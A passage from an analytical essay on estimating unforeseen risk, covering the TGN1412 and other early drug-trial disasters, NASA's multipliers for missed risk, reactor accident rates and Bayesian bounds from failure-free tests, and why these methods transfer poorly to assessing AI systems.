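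The MHRA found lapses in clinical practice but did not think they had caused the reactions. Pincock's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial* reports that Parexel had no formal arrangement for 24-hour medical cover. Attarwala adds inadequate medical records and a doctor without suitable qualifications. The Pharma Letter's *UK TGN1412 report blames unexpected biological effect* quotes an MHRA spokesperson as saying that inspectors often found three or four such discrepancies in a trial. If so, their number would hardly have distinguished this trial from a harmless one. The missing medical cover could still have affected the men's treatment, even if it did not help cause their illness.

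The government then asked a group of experts under Professor Gordon Duff how to make such trials safer. The group published an interim report in July 2006 and a final report with 22 recommendations that December. It concluded that TeGenero had met the formal requirements for testing before a human trial, but that the tests had failed to predict a safe dose.

The two findings are compatible. The MHRA mainly established that people had made and given the drug correctly, while Duff's group considered whether the required tests were good enough. The MHRA was badly placed to judge whether the testing was adequate, because it had approved the trial. Les Rose, a clinical research consultant, concluded in Pharmafile's *Learning from Northwick Park* (2007) that the developers had met every requirement, so some requirements must have been wrong or missing.

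### Unpredicted or unpredictable?

The MHRA called the reaction "unpredicted". Some journalists made the claim stronger. Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials*, for example, summarised the agency's finding as a side effect that could not have been predicted. Rose pointed out that these are different statements.

Several specialists thought the reaction had been predictable. *Still avoiding the question* (Moran, 2006) cites Greg Winter, a pioneer of antibody drugs, and David Glover, who said the basic science was enough to predict it even if the animals had been well. Both spoke after the event, when it is easier to see which facts mattered. But there had been earlier warnings. OKT3, an antibody that also activates T cells, had caused similar reactions two decades before. In a November 2005 report, the Academy of Medical Sciences had warned that many antibodies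 are so specific to humans that they have little effect in the animals used for safety tests. Several MHRA staff had contributed to the report in a personal capacity.

It is less clear that an ordinary laboratory test would have revealed the danger. Hale told Pincock in 2006 that a developer could simply add the antibody to blood and look for cytokines. But Rose reports that when a government laboratory later repeated TeGenero's tests, human cells released cytokines only when they were bound to a surface, and free cells released none. The test Hale described might therefore have given false reassurance.

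According to Rose, TeGenero had not run the surface version, but Hale's 2024 article reproduces a figure from TeGenero's brochure for investigators showing that human T cells released large amounts of three inflammatory cytokines when the company fixed TGN1412 to a surface. Someone had removed the figure from the copy given to the public and to Duff's group, and the MHRA released it only after years of litigation. Hale works for an antibody company and has long argued that developers underrate this kind of reaction, but the figure is stronger evidence than anyone's recollection.

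If the figure is genuine, TeGenero had seen human cells react this way before the trial and could have predicted the kind of reaction, though perhaps not its severity. As with Challenger's O-rings, a reviewer who compared the company's data with its conclusion could then have challenged the low risk rating without any new science.

### Working out the starting dose

In 2006, the usual method for choosing a first dose started from the highest dose that did not harm animals. Duff's group recommended also estimating the minimum anticipated biological effect level, the lowest dose likely to have any effect in a person. Jennifer Sims of AstraZeneca does both calculations for TGN1412 in the slides *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL) and 1st dose*.

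The first method starts from the monkeys' dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram. Small animals generally tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than large ones, so toxicologists scale doses by body surface area. For these monkeys, that means dividing by about three, which gives 16 milligrams per kilogram. A standard safety factor of ten reduces this to 1.6. TeGenero instead used a factor of 160 and got 0.1, which must have looked very cautious.

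The second method can start from human cells. The mouse antibody from which TeGenero derived TGN1412 made human T cells multiply at a concentration of 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. An adult has about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, so 0.25 milligrams would produce that concentration, or roughly 0.003 milligrams per kilogram for someone weighing 70 kilograms.

It can also start from the share of CD28 molecules that the antibody would occupy:

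share occupied = C / (C + K)

Here C is the concentration of free antibody, and K is the concentration at which half the molecules are occupied, 1.88 nanomolar for TGN1412. The trial dose was about 7 milligrams for a 70-kilogram man, which gives an initial concentration of 18.7 nanomolar. The share occupied is 18.7 / (18.7 + 1.88), or about 90%. To occupy only 10%, C must be one ninth of K, or 0.21 nanomolar. That is about 90 times lower than the trial's initial concentration and corresponds to a dose of about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram.

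| Basis for the dose | Milligrams per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Highest dose without harm in monkeys | 50 |
| Human equivalent by body surface area | 16 |
| Human equivalent with a tenfold safety factor | 1.6 |
| Dose the volunteers received | 0.1 |
| Lowest concentration that affected human cells | 0.003 |
| Antibody on 10% of CD28 molecules | 0.001 |

The volunteers therefore received 30 to 100 times the dose at which an effect was likely to begin. Sims notes that occupying 90% of receptors may be acceptable for a drug that blocks them, but less than 10% may be more appropriate for one that activates CD28. TeGenero's 500-fold safety margin was large, but the company based it on harm in monkeys.

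The same antibody later provided some evidence for the low-dose approach. Other developers renamed it TAB08 and gave it to volunteers, starting at a dose about 1,000 times lower than in the original trial. Brown reports that these volunteers released no inflammatory cytokines. However, the developers had a great advantage because they knew what reaction to fear and had a better blood test for it.

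A low starting dose also only postpones the danger. Sims warns that later doses will reach the active range, where the response may rise gently or jump from almost nothing to nearly its maximum. The SPERT reactor tests had shown that a system can cross a sudden threshold with little warning. Calculating the starting dose also depends on knowing the drug's target. If the drug does harm through some other part of the body, a dose based on its intended target, such as CD28, may not be low enough.

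### One person first

Duff's group recommended giving the first dose of a novel, higher-risk drug to one person and then waiting (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). This would very probably have helped at Northwick Park, because staff who waited two hours after the first dose of TGN1412 would have seen one man become ill and could have spared the other five.

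Waiting after the first infusion can protect the other volunteers only if the first person receives the drug. In the TGN1412 trial, one of the first four volunteers, chosen at random, was to have a placebo, so there was a one in four chance that the first man would get the placebo. In that case, a wait after his infusion would have been falsely reassuring.

Staff can follow this rule without knowing what they are looking for, but they have to guess how long to wait before dosing the next person. Duff's group advised basing the interval on the reactions the developer anticipates, so an unanticipated reaction may appear after the second person has taken the drug.

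The group also wanted regulators to have access to independent specialists when judging higher-risk drugs. The TGN1412 papers suggest that independence matters at least as much as expertise. The ethics committee received replies from three immunologists, but only the one on TeGenero's headed paper directly addressed the trial's design. An outsider might have been more willing to question why the antibody would favour regulatory cells, or why eight men had to start on the same morning.

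### Fialuridine and Rennes

These remedies would have fallen short in two other trials. In 1993, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health were testing fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug. Attarwala recounts that mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and woodchucks had shown no toxic reaction to doses a hundred times the human dose. In a pilot study, 43 patients had also taken the drug for two or four weeks, and researchers saw no liver damage when they first examined the results.

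In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients became severely ill. Five died, and the other two survived only with liver transplants. Fialuridine had probably damaged the DNA of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

Lengthening treatment in steps, with a few patients completing a long course before others began one, would have been a more useful precaution than treating one person first or lowering the starting dose, although sick people would have had to wait longer for the drug. Waiting a day, or even a month, after treating the first person would have revealed nothing. A lower starting dose would not have solved the problem if the researchers had then raised it to a level that worked against the virus and kept patients on it for months. Longer animal studies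 might also have helped, since woodchucks in a later experiment lost weight and showed mitochondrial damage from the twelfth week.

Staged exposure protects people only if harm appears before the next step and stopping then prevents the worst of it. With fialuridine, harm did not appear before the next step, and stopping the drug did not prevent the worst of it.

In January 2016, a trial in Rennes, France, tested BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug from the Portuguese company Bial. Healthy volunteers had already taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams, and repeated daily doses of up to 20 milligrams, without serious harm. Six men then began taking 50 milligrams a day. One became ill on the fifth day and later died. The other five received another dose the next morning, before staff understood how ill he was, and were also hospitalised.

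The trial had started with a very low dose and raised it in steps. Waiting a day after the first man's first dose would not have helped, because the harm took five days to appear. If one man had completed the whole course at 50 milligrams before the others began, he might have been the only one harmed. A rule to stop dosing after any unexplained hospital admission would have spared the other five their last dose, but nobody can be sure this would have prevented their injuries.

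Investigators found shortcomings in how the trial was run but concluded that it had complied with the existing rules, according to Research Professional News' *Guidance for early clinical trials changed following death* (2017). Like the Northwick Park trial ten years earlier, it seriously harmed its volunteers despite meeting the formal requirements.

### The European rules in 2026

The European Union issued guidance on first human trials in 2007, after the TGN1412 trial. It revised the guidance after the Rennes trial, partly because developers by then often combined single doses, repeated doses and other studies in one protocol. The revision took effect in February 2018, and in August 2026 it was still the current version on the European Medicines Agency's *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials* page.

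The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human* (2017) still requires developers to confirm that their main safety studies followed good laboratory practice. It also requires them to justify their choice of animal, and warns that a close match between a human and an animal target does not guarantee similar effects. It encourages tests on human cells where these are scientifically relevant. The guidance on animal choice and human cells addresses weaknesses in the case for TGN1412.

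The guideline has separate sections on the starting dose, the maximum dose, the move from single to repeated doses, and precautions between dosing one volunteer and the next. It also covers rules for stopping a trial and for reviewing safety data as they arrive. These rules address what happened at Rennes more directly.

Its most relevant requirement for a first-of-a-kind drug is that the developer must state how uncertain it is about the drug and explain how the trial will deal with the resulting risks. An assessor can then ask for a lower dose or a longer wait without naming a specific hazard. But a developer can underestimate its uncertainty, as TeGenero did, so the assessor still needs enough expertise to disagree.

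### Hazards found after approval

Drugs that pass every stage of testing can still have hazards that nobody has noticed. Trials before approval are too small to reveal rare ones. By the statistical rule of three, if none of 3,000 people has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. Trials may also be too short to reveal harm that develops slowly, and they often exclude the frailer patients who will later take the drug.

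Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, tracked 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years after the US Food and Drug Administration approved them between 2001 and 2010. The agency later took at least one significant safety action on 71 of them (32%). The 123 actions included 3 withdrawals, 61 new or stronger boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings on a US drug label), and 59 other safety communications. The median time from approval to a drug's first action was 4.2 years.

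The count shows that serious new safety information is common even after a long sequence of animal studies, human trials and inspections. It omits any problems that nobody has yet detected. The agency was not necessarily wrong to approve the affected third of the drugs, since most remained on sale and some warnings concerned hazards that doctors already partly knew about. Downing and colleagues found more of these safety actions for drugs with accelerated approval, which the agency can grant on earlier signs of benefit. Having less evidence at approval may have left more to discover later, although those drugs may also have differed in other ways.

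Natalizumab, an antibody for multiple sclerosis, shows how regulators can respond to an unexpected hazard. Hale recounts that its maker withdrew it soon after approval because some patients developed a dangerous brain infection, which occurs when a normally dormant virus becomes active. The drug later returned to the market with controls and monitoring for that infection, which doctors had not known to look for when the first patients took it.

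## How much risk have first assessments missed?

The count of safety actions on new drugs shows how often regulators discover hazards after approval, but not how much danger the first assessments left out. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, tried to measure that for spacecraft and nuclear reactors, with funding from NASA. They divide the chance of a catastrophe into two parts:

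total risk = known risk + missed risk

Known risk comes from accident scenarios that a thorough assessment at the time would have listed and rated about right. Missed risk comes from unknown and underappreciated hazards. The multiplier is total risk divided by known risk. A multiplier of 1 means the assessment missed nothing, and 5 means the missed risk was four times as large as the known risk. NASA's *Understanding Risk* (2024), a training presentation, still adds a term for missed risk to the summed risk of the listed scenarios.

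NASA sets limits on the probability of losing a crew. Its policies did not require any margin between the limit and the calculated probability, although managers routinely hold reserves for a spacecraft's mass, cost and schedule. Benjamin and colleagues point out that leaving no margin assumes the calculation misses little risk. They doubt that, partly because cost estimates have also been too low. Adjusted for inflation, the estimated costs of Apollo, the Shuttle and two space telescopes grew to between 3 and 4.6 times their original levels, though most of those figures come from Wikipedia.

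### The Shuttle in hindsight

The Shuttle is the most detailed case because NASA kept improving its risk assessment until the last flights. In 1982, a contractor estimated from engineering judgement that the chance of losing a crew was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later, analysts who relied more on failure data estimated 1 in 35. NASA's first in-house probabilistic risk assessment, a partial one from 1995, gave 1 in 131, and a similar unpublished analysis in 1998 gave 1 in 234.

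In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) recalculated the Shuttle's risk at important points in the programme, based on the design features it had at the time. The calculations used NASA's full model, which by then included the lessons of both accidents and 30 years of flying. Hamlin estimated the risk for the first flight, in 1981, at about 1 in 12.

To estimate how much of this a good assessment could have included in 1981, Benjamin and colleagues changed the probabilities of booster failure, which destroyed Challenger, and of debris strikes during launch, which led to the loss of Columbia. They replaced the hindsight figures with the ones analysts assigned after NASA had dealt with both problems, each roughly 1 in 1,000. The total risk fell to about 1 in 42, so the multiplier for the first flight was about 3.5. They put it at about 5 just before Challenger and about 3 before the 87th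 flight, in 1997.

One author constructed the 1 in 42 estimate in hindsight, by assuming that an analyst in 1981 would have worried as little about the original O-rings and foam as later analysts did about the improved versions. This assumption seems to fit what many managers believed. A more worried analyst would have rated both hazards higher, which would make the multiplier smaller.

The 1 in 12 figure is also hard to confirm. If the risk was 1 in 12 on every flight, NASA had only about a 12% chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger accident safely, so either NASA was lucky or the figure is somewhat too high. The 1982 estimate fits the flight record less well, because even at 1 in 1,000 there was only about a 2.5% chance of losing a Shuttle in the first 25 flights.

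Hamlin also found that the risk hardly fell over those 25 flights and then changed in steps. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%. In the late 1990s, NASA followed a federal directive to stop using Freon when applying foam to the fuel tank. This change unexpectedly caused more debris strikes and raised the risk by about 80%. Changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%. Operating experience therefore did little to reduce the missed risk until an accident forced NASA to act.

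### Rockets and reactors

Rockets have failed often enough to allow a more direct comparison. Benjamin and colleagues collected the launch records of 19 rocket families that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of these families had launched at least five times by the end of 1999. Their first five launches each, 75 in total, included 21 failures (28%). Of all launches by the 19 families, about 7% failed.

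Part of this fourfold difference comes from improvements in technology, which typically cut known risks by about half, so the difference is not itself a multiplier. The study therefore looks at three rocket families separately. The initial multiplier was about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, treated as one family, and about 3 for the American Atlas. It was about 1 for Delta, whose designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Five of Thor's ten launches in its first year had failed, which revealed hazards before Delta was designed.

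Few of these rockets had a risk assessment that could show what their engineers knew. The estimate of the known part of the risk appears to come from projecting the slow decline in later failures back to the first flight. That is a reasonable guess, but it measures how quickly a rocket improved more directly than what anyone had overlooked.

The study also fits a curve to the early flights of the three rocket families and the Shuttle:

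risk after n flights = initial risk × e^(−0.018n)

After 40 flights the risk is about half its initial value, and after 125 it is about a tenth. Benjamin and colleagues explain that the risk fell because engineers in every programme removed the cause of each failure once they had seen it. Learning this way can take many failures, and Atlas failed ten times in its first 19 flights. The curve also fits the Shuttle badly. It starts at 13%, well above the 8% Hamlin calculated for the first flight, and it falls smoothly, whereas Hamlin found almost no improvement before Challenger. The halving after 40 flights is therefore a rough description of rockets that failed often and had no crew. A system that rarely fails may keep its missed hazards for much longer.

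WASH-1400, Rasmussen's 1975 study of nuclear power, predicted one core melt in every 20,000 years of operation by a single reactor. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors worldwide had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents with core melting: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima once because a single event started it. Counting the three reactors that melted there separately would raise the ratio to between six and seven.

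They classify only Fukushima as the result of a known risk. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments misled the operators, which WASH-1400 had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk assessments then left out. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to WASH-1400's prediction. This suggests that WASH-1400 was fairly accurate about the hazards it covered and erred mainly by omitting others.

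Three accidents are too few to establish the factor of four. If the WASH-1400 rate had been correct for every reactor, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from just under 1 to about 12. In addition, WASH-1400 studied American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different design. The paper suggests that the ratio may initially have been as high as ten, because the first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years. But measuring over a period that ends soon after an accident tends to make the accident rate look high.

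Other data give similar numbers. Early failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rate for some hydraulic and mechanical equipment, and up to 6 times for army systems such as helicopters and radar. Using a figure from the Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues attribute a factor of two to better technology. Dividing by that factor leaves multipliers of about 6 and 3.

### What sets the multiplier

The study uses this history to set guidelines for systems that have not yet operated. In the table below, "novelty" means new technology, a new combination of existing technologies, a design scaled up beyond what engineers understand, or parts so closely linked that problems spread quickly between them.

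| Multiplier | Type of programme | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same or an equivalent system has operated at least 125 times and its risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz after 125 flights |
| About 2 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, no significant novelty | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 3 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety, rather hierarchical management, significant novelty | Atlas, first 75 flights |
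| About 3 | Significant time pressure and novelty, but safety ahead of cost and schedule, and inclusive management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, had the post-Columbia improvements been in place |
| About 5 | Significant time pressure and novelty, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, rather hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, with looser support from reactors and studies of human error |
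| Up to 10 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, very hierarchical management, technology well beyond existing knowledge | Soyuz, first 75 flights |

An auditor can investigate most of these conditions without knowing what the missed hazards are. They can use schedules, budgets, minutes and interviews to find out how hard managers are pressing for a launch date and whether engineers can tell them bad news. These conditions also plausibly matter. One method for estimating human error multiplies the error rate by five for people who are continually short of time. Weak oversight of several suppliers can leave a mismatch that no single supplier notices. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation's software used metric units and another's used imperial.

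The fourth and fifth rows describe programmes with the same time pressure and novelty but different management. Their multipliers of 3 and 5 mean that missed risk is twice the known risk in one and four times the known risk in the other. If these multipliers are right, putting safety first and listening to staff halves the ratio of missed to known risk. Among the older technologies, this is the strongest evidence that facts about process are relevant to hazards nobody has listed.

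But the fourth row is based on a calculation of how the early Shuttle would have done with improvements NASA made two decades later, not on a real programme. Those improvements included engineering measures, such as photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for damage, so the row doesn't isolate the effect of management. Comparing the real rockets doesn't isolate it either, because Soyuz was the most rushed and among the newest, while Delta was under the least pressure and used the most familiar technology. With so few programmes, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from management and how much from starting with Thor's proven parts.

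The study also defined its categories after the results were known and did not test them on other programmes. The categories fit even the original cases loosely. The table gives programmes like Delta a multiplier of about 2, although the study estimated about 1 for Delta itself. The direction of the effect is more credible than the size of each step.

### Using a multiplier

Suppose NASA will accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing a new spacecraft on its first flight, and the programme has a multiplier of 5. The calculated risk must then be no more than 0.01 / 5 = 0.002, or 1 in 500, which leaves 0.008 as an allowance for missed risk. A calculated risk of 1 in 200 would seem comfortably within the limit, but multiplying it by 5 gives a total risk of 1 in 40. The 1 in 500 calculation is from NASA's system safety handbook (NASA, 2014), whose examples are meant to illustrate a way of thinking,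 not to argue for particular values.

The multiplier depends on process evidence. If an auditor confirmed that the programme put safety ahead of its schedule and that managers listened to engineers, the multiplier might be 3 and the allowed calculated risk 1 in 300. If a later audit found that managers had begun to put the launch date ahead of safety, the limit would return to 1 in 500. Under the handbook, NASA should reconsider the requirement when changes in the system or its management undermine the reasons for the margin.

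*The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) makes the builder responsible for arguing that its calculated risk is within the limit, and the body that set the limit responsible for justifying the allowance for missed risk. This division is sensible because a builder under pressure to launch has an interest in keeping that allowance small. It also means the customer cannot approve the system just by checking the builder's arithmetic.

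Multiplying also assumes that missed risk falls in proportion when engineers reduce known risk. Benjamin and colleagues defend this assumption with the orbital photographs, which NASA introduced because of foam but which could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. They accept that a narrow repair would not reduce missed risk. Suppose a spacecraft has a known risk of 0.4% and a missed risk of 1.6%, a total of 2%. If engineers halve the known risk with repairs that help only against the listed scenarios, the calculated risk falls to 0.2%, which meets the 1 in 500 limit, but the total is still 1.8%, almost twice what NASA was willing to accept. An auditor would therefore need to know both the calculated risk and how the developer reduced it.

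### How far the numbers apply to unknown hazards

Benjamin and colleagues regard both Shuttle losses as the result of underappreciated hazards, because people at NASA already knew about the O-rings and the foam. They attribute the lack of unknown hazards to mature technology and thorough testing, including uncrewed flights. That explanation is doubtful, since the Shuttle carried a crew on its first flight into space. But their classification of the two accidents seems right.

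The Shuttle's multiplier of 5 therefore measures how badly people misjudged hazards they had identified. The evidence about hazards nobody had thought of comes mainly from the early rockets and reactors, where the study does not separate unknown hazards from underappreciated ones. Hamlin's model may still omit hazards that never caused trouble in the Shuttle's 135 flights, so even 1 in 12 could be too low.

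The table's multipliers are meant to apply only when the calculated risk is consistent with results from comparable systems that have both substantial operating experience and full probabilistic risk assessments. They can correct the usual errors of a good assessment, but they do not apply to a partial one that deliberately leaves out major sources of risk. For example, multiplying the 1982 Shuttle estimate by 5 gives a risk between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000, still far below 1 in 12.

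This condition is hard to meet for a first-of-a-kind system. NASA could partly meet it for a new rocket, because even an unusual rocket has engines, tanks and guidance equipment with a long record.

### Can an undiscovered failure have a probability?

Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, argue that a risk assessment cannot include failures nobody has discovered. In their account, a catastrophe can happen only if a triggering event occurs while a reactor's protective systems are unavailable. Engineers can estimate the chance of this from what they know so far, such as the design, test results and maintenance records. But if the triggering event is what first reveals a fault in the protective systems, nothing known beforehand describes that fault. Wortman and Kee conclude that the fault's probability is undefined, and that only a clairvoyant could know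 when engineers had found every such fault.

Their example is the South Texas Project, a nuclear power station that shut down unexpectedly in December 1995 after an electrical fault. All 57 control rods were supposed to drop fully into the core, but three stopped less than three inches from the bottom. The rods had passed a test of how quickly they fell after the last refuelling. Investigators found that fuel assemblies already exposed to radiation could buckle, a problem engineers had not recognised in this type of reactor. The shutdown still worked because the designers had given the rods more stopping power than they needed, and that margin protected the plant against a fault that no assessment had listed.

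The argument is correct in practice, because engineers have no information from which to calculate the probability of a particular fault they have not imagined. That probability is not strictly undefined, though, because in standard probability theory an event in the model has a conditional probability whether or not anyone has observed it.

Benjamin and colleagues instead estimate the total risk from such faults in similar programmes. In the same way, a publisher cannot say which misprints remain in a new book, but can estimate how many there will be from earlier books by the same printer. Either estimate is useful only if the new case resembles the earlier ones. Wortman and Kee's objection is therefore strongest for the most novel systems, because engineers have neither a description of the fault nor a suitable set of earlier systems.

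Wortman and Kee recommend defence in depth and generous safety margins instead of relying on calculated probabilities, which they expect always to be too optimistic. An assessor can follow this advice and still use a multiplier to show that a calculated risk is too high. Using one to declare a novel system safe is much harder to justify, because the multiplier could itself be wrong by a factor of several.

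### Why the multipliers do not transfer to AI

The most capable AI systems have no baseline failure rate to multiply. Rocket engineers can agree on what counts as a lost vehicle and count the losses over thousands of launches, but AI developers have no comparable series of catastrophic failures. They also have no older family of systems with both a long record and a full probabilistic risk assessment. If a developer guessed that its model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the figure would still be a guess after multiplying it by 5 or 10.

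The rate of improvement does not carry over to AI models either. Forty rocket flights are 40 separate trials, and after each one engineers can find out whether the rocket failed and why. It is unclear what would count as one trial of an AI model that millions of people use at once, and a harmful action might go unnoticed. Retraining could also introduce new hazards before developers have found the old ones.

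The conditions in the table are still worth checking. At Larkfield, the hypothetical AI developer, an auditor could find out whether a competitor's launch had shortened the testing period, whether safety staff could delay a release, and how far the new model went beyond what the company understood. Bad answers would justify expecting more missed risk and demanding stronger barriers or a slower release. The auditor could not use them to calculate how much risk had been missed, and good answers would not show that the remaining risk was small.

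## How far can process evidence and failure-free tests be turned into a number?

NASA's multipliers depend on a record of past accidents, but a developer without such a record can still run tests and count the failures. If there are none, simple statistics give an upper bound on how often the system might still fail. Adding an audit's findings to the calculation is harder, because an audit doesn't produce a failure rate.

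### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose Larkfield gives its new model 300 tasks, chosen at random from the kind customers will set, and the model does nothing harmful. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. Statisticians conventionally take as the upper limit the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

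This is the rule of three mentioned earlier for drug trials. After 300 clean trials, Larkfield can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. After a million, the limit is 3 in a million, but a model that handled ten million tasks a day could still fail 30 times a day. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence it takes 4,602, according to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

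Two papers from 1993 explain why this approach cannot establish the rates that aviation requires. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

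Engineers had hoped to save time by extrapolating from the way failures become rarer as they fix bugs. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input was 98% after one fix and 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a failure-free test. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. Giving even odds on a billion hours would require watching a billion hours without failure. An observer can conclude much more from a short test only if they already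 had good reason to trust the program.

### Process evidence as the chance of no fault

Process evidence could supply that reason. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini point out that good development practices aim to prevent, find and remove faults. Evidence that engineers followed these practices therefore supports a probability that the software has no faults at all, which they call the probability of perfection. The evidence does not directly support any particular failure rate above zero.

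Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how to combine this probability with test results. Their method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors update a probability as evidence arrives but make the most pessimistic assumption about whatever they don't know.

Let p be the probability, before testing, that the system has no relevant fault. If it does have one, it fails each trial with an unknown probability q. After n clean trials, the chance of failure at the next trial is

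(1 − p) q (1 − q)^n / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n]

The numerator is the probability that the system is faulty, passes all n trials and then fails. The denominator is the total probability of passing all n trials, either because the system is faultless or because it is faulty but happened not to fail.

Since nobody knows q, the assessor uses the value that gives the largest result. That value is slightly above 1/n, because a fault that caused frequent failures would almost certainly have shown up in the tests, and one that hardly ever caused a failure would add little risk. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that spreading probability over several values of q cannot give a larger result.

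For p = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the worst q is about 0.00104. A system that failed at that rate would have a 35% chance of passing all 1,000 trials. Passing them therefore reduces the probability that the system is faulty from 10% to about 3.8%. Multiplying 3.8% by 0.00104 gives about 4 in 100,000.

| Probability of no fault before testing (p) | Worst failure rate if faulty (q) | Highest chance of failure at the next trial, after 1,000 clean ones |
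|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00100 | 4 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.00104 | 4 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.00128 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 0 | 1 | No useful bound |

If p is zero, the expression reduces to q, which could be anything up to 1. Larkfield could still use the rule of three, but that gives a confidence limit on the failure rate, not the probability of failure at the next trial. When p is high, cutting the chance of a fault from 10% to 1% improves the bound about as much as running ten times as many failure-free trials.

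The pessimism about q makes a large difference. If an assessor instead treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for a faulty system, then with p = 0.5 the chance of failure after 1,000 clean trials is about one in a million, almost 300 times lower than the bound in the table. The difference comes entirely from this assumption, which nobody has checked. The assumption looks cautious because it means a faulty system would fail half the time on average, but a few clean trials quickly rule out the high rates.

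The bounds in the table apply to one further trial. Strigini and Povyakalo also consider a fleet of cars whose safety software has run for a year without failure. If p was 0.5, the chance of another year without failure is above 80% even in the worst case, and if p was 0.9, it is above 95%. For longer future periods, the guaranteed probability falls towards p. A single failure reduces the probability of no fault to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as a strength, because engineers would normally withdraw such a product until they had explained the failure.

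An assessor who cannot give a probability of perfection may still have a useful opinion. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who will say only that they are 99% sure the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. Before any tests, the cautious estimate of the failure rate is about 1 in 95, and 50 clean trials reduce it to about 1 in 1,700. More clean trials can never bring it below 1 in 2,000, because the assessor has not ruled out a rate just below that limit. Giving some probability to perfection removes this floor. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends these methods to find the worst result across a collection of possible starting beliefs.

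### Where p could come from

The most natural source for p is the record of earlier systems built by the same process. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer who starts with no opinion about a process and has seen it succeed in all m of its previous uses:

chance that the next use succeeds = (m + 1) / (m + 2)

Ten successes give a probability of 11/12, or about 92%. Reaching 99% takes 98 successes, which few developers of safety-critical systems have. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

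We also can't be certain that the earlier products were faultless, because they may only have run for a long time without a known failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Strigini and Povyakalo address this by assigning the good products a very low failure rate instead of zero, which preserves much of the benefit if the rate is low enough.

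Another possible source is a checking method's track record. If inspections usually catch a known share of faults, and engineers can estimate how many there were before inspection, they can estimate the chance that none remain. According to the 2011 article, hardly anyone collects the necessary data, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

The first system built by a new process has m = 0, and the formula gives a probability of one half. This represents only the observer's lack of an opinion, yet putting it into the bound with 1,000 clean trials gives 3 in 10,000, which looks like a finding about the system. Bishop and colleagues think experts could reasonably believe in perfection when software has a simple job, a simple design and some mathematical verification. For a complicated system with no predecessors, p could be close to zero, and there may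 be no evidence for a higher value.

An established developer may be able to justify a high p for one familiar component. The auditor could check whether the same people used the same methods on a similar task and, if so, apply the component's record to it alone. That record doesn't justify the same p for the whole system, because its parts may interact in new ways.

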